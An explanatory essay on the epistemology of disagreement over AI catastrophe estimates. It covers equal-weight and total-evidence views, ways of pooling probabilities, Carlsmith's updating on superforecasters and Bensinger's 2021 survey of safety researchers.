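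The calculation with Bayes' rule gives the same results in reverse. Suppose a sceptic is certain that the evidence favours a low risk, and makes the same assumptions about how often flawed and sound methods give high numbers. On seeing somebody's 95%, the sceptic will conclude that there is an 84% chance of a flaw. Bensinger's side could conclude the same about the sceptic's 5%. Both could do the arithmetic correctly without examining any of the other's reasoning.

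## Decide how far to move when no error is found

Two people may run every check described so far, find no mistake in either estimate, and still be far apart. Suppose Carlsmith, at 5%, and Kokotajlo, at 65%, both used sound methods. The odds at 65% are about 35 times the odds at 5%. Philosophers are divided on whether such a disagreement is itself a reason for either person to change their estimate. Most of their examples involve *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence on a question and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

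### The equal-weight view

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines splitting a restaurant bill with four friends. He and one of them each work out the shares in their heads. He gets $43 and she gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in her answer as in his own. He hasn't found a mistake in his sum, but he knows that at least one of them has made one, and he has no evidence apart from the two sums that it was her.

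In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga calls this the equal weight view and argues that denying it leads to absurdity. Suppose you and a peer disagree about 100 sums, and each time you think you are 70% likely to be right. You should then expect to have been right about 70 of them, which would make you the better judge, even though you haven't checked any answers. Elga's rule is that you should be as confident in your answer as you would have been, before considering the question, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. For a peer, that is 50%. For an adviser who is usually better than you, it is lower, so you should move further.

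If people applied the rule to every dispute, it seems they would have no firm opinions on anything their clever friends dispute. Elga replies that in complicated disputes people rarely count their opponents as peers. Two people who disagree about AI catastrophe usually also disagree about instrumental convergence, the comparison with evolution and how governments respond to disasters. Each already thinks the other is wrong about many related questions, so neither needs to expect the other to be right half the time. King also suggests, in *Disagreement*, that it is hard to find people who disagree with us and really are our peers.

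Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some philosophers reject the view, so its supporters should become less confident in it. Someone who is 90% sure of the view and meets a peer who is 10% sure would have to drop to 50%, and would then have much less reason to split the difference next time. Elga later replied that any basic rule for forming beliefs must make an exception for itself.

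### Right reasons and total evidence

Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that equal weight ignores how well each person has reasoned. In 2005 he defended what other philosophers call the *right-reasons view*. On this view, if two people have the same evidence and only one has weighed it correctly, that person may keep their opinion and the other should change theirs.

By 2010 Kelly had moved to the *total evidence view*, which adds people's opinions to the original evidence. Suppose the original evidence about AI supports 5%. Carlsmith has weighed it well, but Kokotajlo's opinion still gives him some reason to go higher. Kokotajlo has to move much further, because both the original evidence and Carlsmith's opinion support a lower probability than his.

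Kelly's main example against equal weight involves two people who reason badly. If the evidence supports 5% but one of them says 60% and the other 70%, equal weight requires both to move to 65%. Kelly finds it hard to believe that 65% becomes reasonable just because two people have averaged their mistakes. But he accepts that when a large number of people reach the same answer independently, their opinions can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

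Carlsmith and Kokotajlo can't easily apply Kelly's view, since each thinks he is the one who has weighed the evidence well. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Jon Matheson's defence of equal weight, warns that people who stand firm often end up claiming private evidence that the other side lacks, or deciding that the other side was never a peer. Kelly could reply that an account of who is reasonable can be correct even if people can't apply it during an argument.

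### Permissivism

Both positions are easiest to defend if each body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which philosophers call *uniqueness*. Permissivists deny this. They think two people can reasonably reach different credences from the same evidence if they start from different reasonable priors, or differ in how much they care about missing a truth compared with believing a falsehood. If they are right, learning that someone else has a different number doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake.

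Roger White has argued against the view that the same evidence can permit both belief and disbelief. If it can, he asks, why not take a pill that gives you one of them at random? Permissivists, who hold this view, usually answer that the choice isn't arbitrary from a person's own perspective, because that person's standards support one answer.

Someone can also be permissive about small gaps between estimates but not about large ones. If the evidence permits anything from 3% to 15%, Carlsmith's 5% and his later "more than 10%" may both be reasonable, but Kokotajlo's 65% is not. If it permits anything from 2% to 70%, all three may be reasonable. A permissivist therefore has to say how wide the range is, and that argument will look much like the original one about AI.

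| View | Carlsmith, at 5% | Kokotajlo, at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, with a simple average | Rises to 35% | Falls to 35% |
| Right reasons, if the evidence supports 5% | Stays | Falls to 5% |
| Right reasons, if the evidence supports 65% | Rises to 65% | Stays |
| Total evidence, if the evidence supports 5% | Rises a little | Falls most of the way |
| Permissivism, if the evidence permits both | May stay | May stay |

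A grant-maker with no estimate of its own can't use the last row. It has to decide how much to spend, so it needs a single number, or at least a single policy, even if both of its advisers are reasonable.

### Judging reliability without the disputed reasoning

How much to move depends on how reliable the other person is, and people disagree about which evidence they may use to judge that. *Disagreement as evidence* (Christensen, 2009) identifies a principle, often called *independence*, that divides philosophers. Under this principle, you should set aside the reasoning behind your own opinion when you decide how much someone else's should count against it.

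By this standard, Carlsmith may judge the superforecasters by how many hours they spent on his report, how well they forecast other events, and whether they could summarise his argument accurately, but not by their answer of 1%. Bensinger breaks the standard when he infers from Carlsmith's 5% that the method is faulty, unless he has another reason to distrust it. Harms meets the standard when he finds double counting in Bentham's Bulldog's stages, because people can recognise that error whatever they think about AI.

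Kelly objects that independence makes people throw away relevant evidence. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that an AI system has secretly run every government since 2015. Your best reason to distrust this person is that the claim is absurd given everything you know about governments and computers. If you set that knowledge aside, you may have only their education and manners to judge them by, and those may give you no reason for distrust.

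Christensen has a partial answer in another version of the restaurant case, where the friend says that each share is $450, more than the entire bill. He can dismiss her figure without relying on his own sum, because anybody can see that a share can't exceed the total. He also knows that he isn't joking or drunk, and can't be as sure about her. But forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such agreed limit. Critics of Thorstad's one in five million and Yampolskiy's 99.9% may feel that these figures are as absurd as the $450 share, but neither Thorstad nor Yampolskiy ever accepted a limit that would rule out his own figure.

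*What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen and argues that nobody can judge on impartial grounds whether someone is a peer. This may be true of a dispute as broad as the one about AI, because a person who sets aside every belief connected with it might have almost nothing left to judge by. The principle of judging on impartial grounds is more useful for smaller questions. For example, someone can assess whether another person is good at estimating how fast companies adopt new technology without first deciding whether AI will kill everybody.

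### The pooling rule

People who decide to meet in the middle still have to choose a middle. After the adversarial collaboration, the medians for existential catastrophe were 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds is

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of 1.7%. The choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of about six.

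| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 65% and 5% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 95% and 5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that only one group has judged the evidence correctly and that each is equally likely to be that group. The credences of 20% and 0.12% then each have a 50% chance of being right, and their average is about 10%. The arithmetic mean also gives the same total when people divide an event into parts. Suppose the concerned group's 20% consists of 19% for extinction and 1% for other existential catastrophes, and the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.1%. The arithmetic means of the parts still add up to about 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 0.7% and 0.3% for the parts, which add up to 1.0%, but it gives 1.7% for the whole event.

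The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks both groups are reading the same evidence with random error, and that each is as likely to multiply the true odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It also gives the same result whether people pool the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups see evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The arithmetic mean gives 36% if people pool before updating and 28% if they pool afterward, while the geometric mean of odds gives 8% either way. On forecasting questions that have resolved, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score somewhat better than the arithmetic mean, but few of those questions were about events with probabilities as low as 0.12%.

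Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean can mislead when one estimate is tiny. The arithmetic mean hardly changes if the sceptics say one in a million instead of 0.12%, so it barely reflects how much lower their estimate is. In the same case the geometric mean falls to 0.05%, so one person who carelessly writes too many zeros can almost cancel everyone else's estimate. The format of a question can change people's small estimates by a factor of thousands, so this is a serious practical objection to using the geometric mean with untrained respondents.

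Any kind of averaging can also be wrong in principle. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is safe and then hears that a colleague, working separately, is 96% confident. The doctor should become more confident, even though any average of the two figures is below 97%. Similarly, suppose two people start at 20% for AI catastrophe and each comes down to 5% because of independent evidence. Combining their evidence gives about 1%. If both came down because they read the same essays, the combined estimate stays at 5%. Most people who publish estimates of AI risk have read many of the same essays.

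People who have chosen a rule still have to decide what to pool. Carlsmith and Kokotajlo get 17.5% if they average their probabilities for each of the six premises and then multiply, but about 24% if they multiply first and then average the two products. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) argues that several obvious ways of turning "equal weight" into numbers are untenable.

### How far Carlsmith moved towards the superforecasters

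In October 2023 Carlsmith explained why the superforecasters' 1% estimate had moved him only somewhat. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much. He was also unsure how far to defer to their numbers without convincing arguments, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

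The last reason is the strongest, because people should change their estimates less in response to evidence they expected. Suppose his estimate was 10%, and he would have raised it to 15% if the superforecasters had matched or exceeded it. If he had thought it 80% likely that their estimate would be lower than his, their low answer should reduce his only to 8.75%. If he had thought both results equally likely, it should reduce his to 5%. He hadn't recorded a forecast of their answers, but thought he would have expected lower numbers. He accepted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little, since higher numbers would have made him more confident.

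Carlsmith's first reason, that he finds the superforecasters' arguments unconvincing, is weaker because, by Christensen's principle, whether those arguments are convincing is part of the dispute. He also conceded that much forecasting skill may lie in how a person weighs familiar considerations, which is hard to put in writing. Superforecasters could therefore be right without offering any argument he hadn't heard.

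He had a better reason to resist moving toward the superforecasters on the last premise, to which they gave only 40%. Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends largely on ethics, and superforecasters have no special record on ethical questions. If they had given that premise 95%, as he did, and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would have risen from 1% to about 2.4%.

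Kokotajlo argued for deference in the opposite direction. Carlsmith's summary of Kokotajlo's review lists an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists" among Kokotajlo's reasons for a high estimate. Giving pessimists even a small weight can raise an estimate a lot. Suppose someone at 2% gives a 10% weight to people who say 90%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90%, or 10.8%. Anyone who stays at 5% can give those pessimists a weight of at most 5.6%, even if they would otherwise put the risk at zero.

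The argument relies on the arithmetic mean, though. If the same person averages the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, they reach only 3.6%. They may also have already taken the pessimists' views into account when they settled on 2%. And a pessimist who asks sceptics for minimal deference should also defer a little to them. If Kokotajlo gave a 10% weight to the sceptics' 0.12%, his 65% would fall to 58.5%, a much smaller change in the odds than the arithmetic mean produces for the person at 2%.

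### The 2021 survey of safety researchers

Deferring to specialists requires knowing what they think. In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. He repeated the guess in his exchange with Carlsmith, and a reader offered to bet against it. In May 2021, Bensinger tested it by sending a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied.

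| Reason the future's value would be drastically lower than it could have been | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | about 40% | 30% |

Among the safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question. Bensinger had predicted 80%. He reported the missed prediction and said it cast some doubt on his original claim.

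The medians are much higher than Carlsmith's 5%, but the questions had no deadline and covered any drastic loss of value from these causes. Someone could answer 20% and still give 5% to a catastrophe by 2070. The respondents also disagreed widely. One gave about 2% on both questions and another gave 98% and 96%, so safety researchers have no single view to defer to. On the second question, the mean was 80% among the five respondents who named MIRI and 28% among those who named other organisations.

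An earlier survey reached lower numbers. In August 2020, other researchers asked 135 people at a partly overlapping set of organisations about existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, and 75 replied. The mean was 23% and the median 10%, although including misuse should have raised the answers. About 2% of the respondents who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with 19% in Bensinger's survey. The earlier survey also offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. But Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI, and some had followed the argument with Carlsmith.

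### Pressure and self-selection

Bensinger suspected that people feel pressure to give moderate numbers, and one reader of his survey results described experiencing it. After two conversations with people likely to dislike high numbers, this reader noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of AI transforming the world within ten years. If this were common, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than signed ones. Bensinger's results were indeed about the fourth highest of some 15 estimates that another reader had collected. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower numbers than his, so pressure on public statements can't be the whole explanation.

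Deference can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose a pessimist whose estimate is 30% knows that readers whose estimate is 5% will move only a fifth of the way towards any number they hear. If the pessimist honestly says 30%, the readers will move to 10%. To move them to 20%, the pessimist would have to say 80%. A sceptic who wants to calm people has the same reason to say 0.01% instead of 1%.

Self-selection can raise a field's average estimate without anybody being dishonest. Suppose the evidence supports 10%, but only a third of people estimate 10%, while a third estimate 2% and a third estimate 30%. The average across everyone is 14%. If people's chance of entering AI safety is proportional to their estimate, the average inside the field is about 24%. But if some people enter early because they are better at noticing danger, as Max Daniel suggested they might, adjusting the field's average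 downwards would discard information.

Later changes of opinion can help to distinguish between these explanations. If random error drew people into the field, their estimates should tend to fall as they learn more. If they were quick to notice a real danger, other people's estimates should tend to rise towards theirs. The evidence so far is mixed. The median AI researcher became more worried between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration became slightly less worried. News may have affected both, so neither is a clean test.

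### When a motive is evidence of error

Suspicion about someone's motive can justify giving their estimate less weight, but not treating it as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a critic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% hears a careful stranger give a low estimate. The critic thinks an honest stranger would give a low estimate 20% of the time if the evidence favours catastrophe and 60% of the time if it doesn't. If the stranger is honest, the critic should fall to 7.7%. If there is a 50% chance that the stranger would give a low estimate whatever the evidence, the two figures become 60% and 80%, and the critic should fall to 15.8%. If the stranger would certainly have given a low estimate, the critic should stay at 20%.

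To show that a motive has distorted a particular estimate, a critic needs evidence about that estimate. The person who made it may give different numbers to different audiences, or accept weak arguments for giving a premise a low probability while rejecting equally good ones for a high probability. Even the person's allies could recognise either of these as an error. A motive that would fit any answer is not evidence of distortion. For instance, Open Philanthropy was already spending money on AI risk, which might have encouraged Carlsmith to find a large risk, but it also had a reputation to protect, which might have encouraged him to find a modest one.

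Suspicion about motives matters most when a stranger gives a probability without reasons, because the listener has nothing else to judge it by. Once someone has published their premises and reasons, other people can check those directly, and a guess about motives adds much less.
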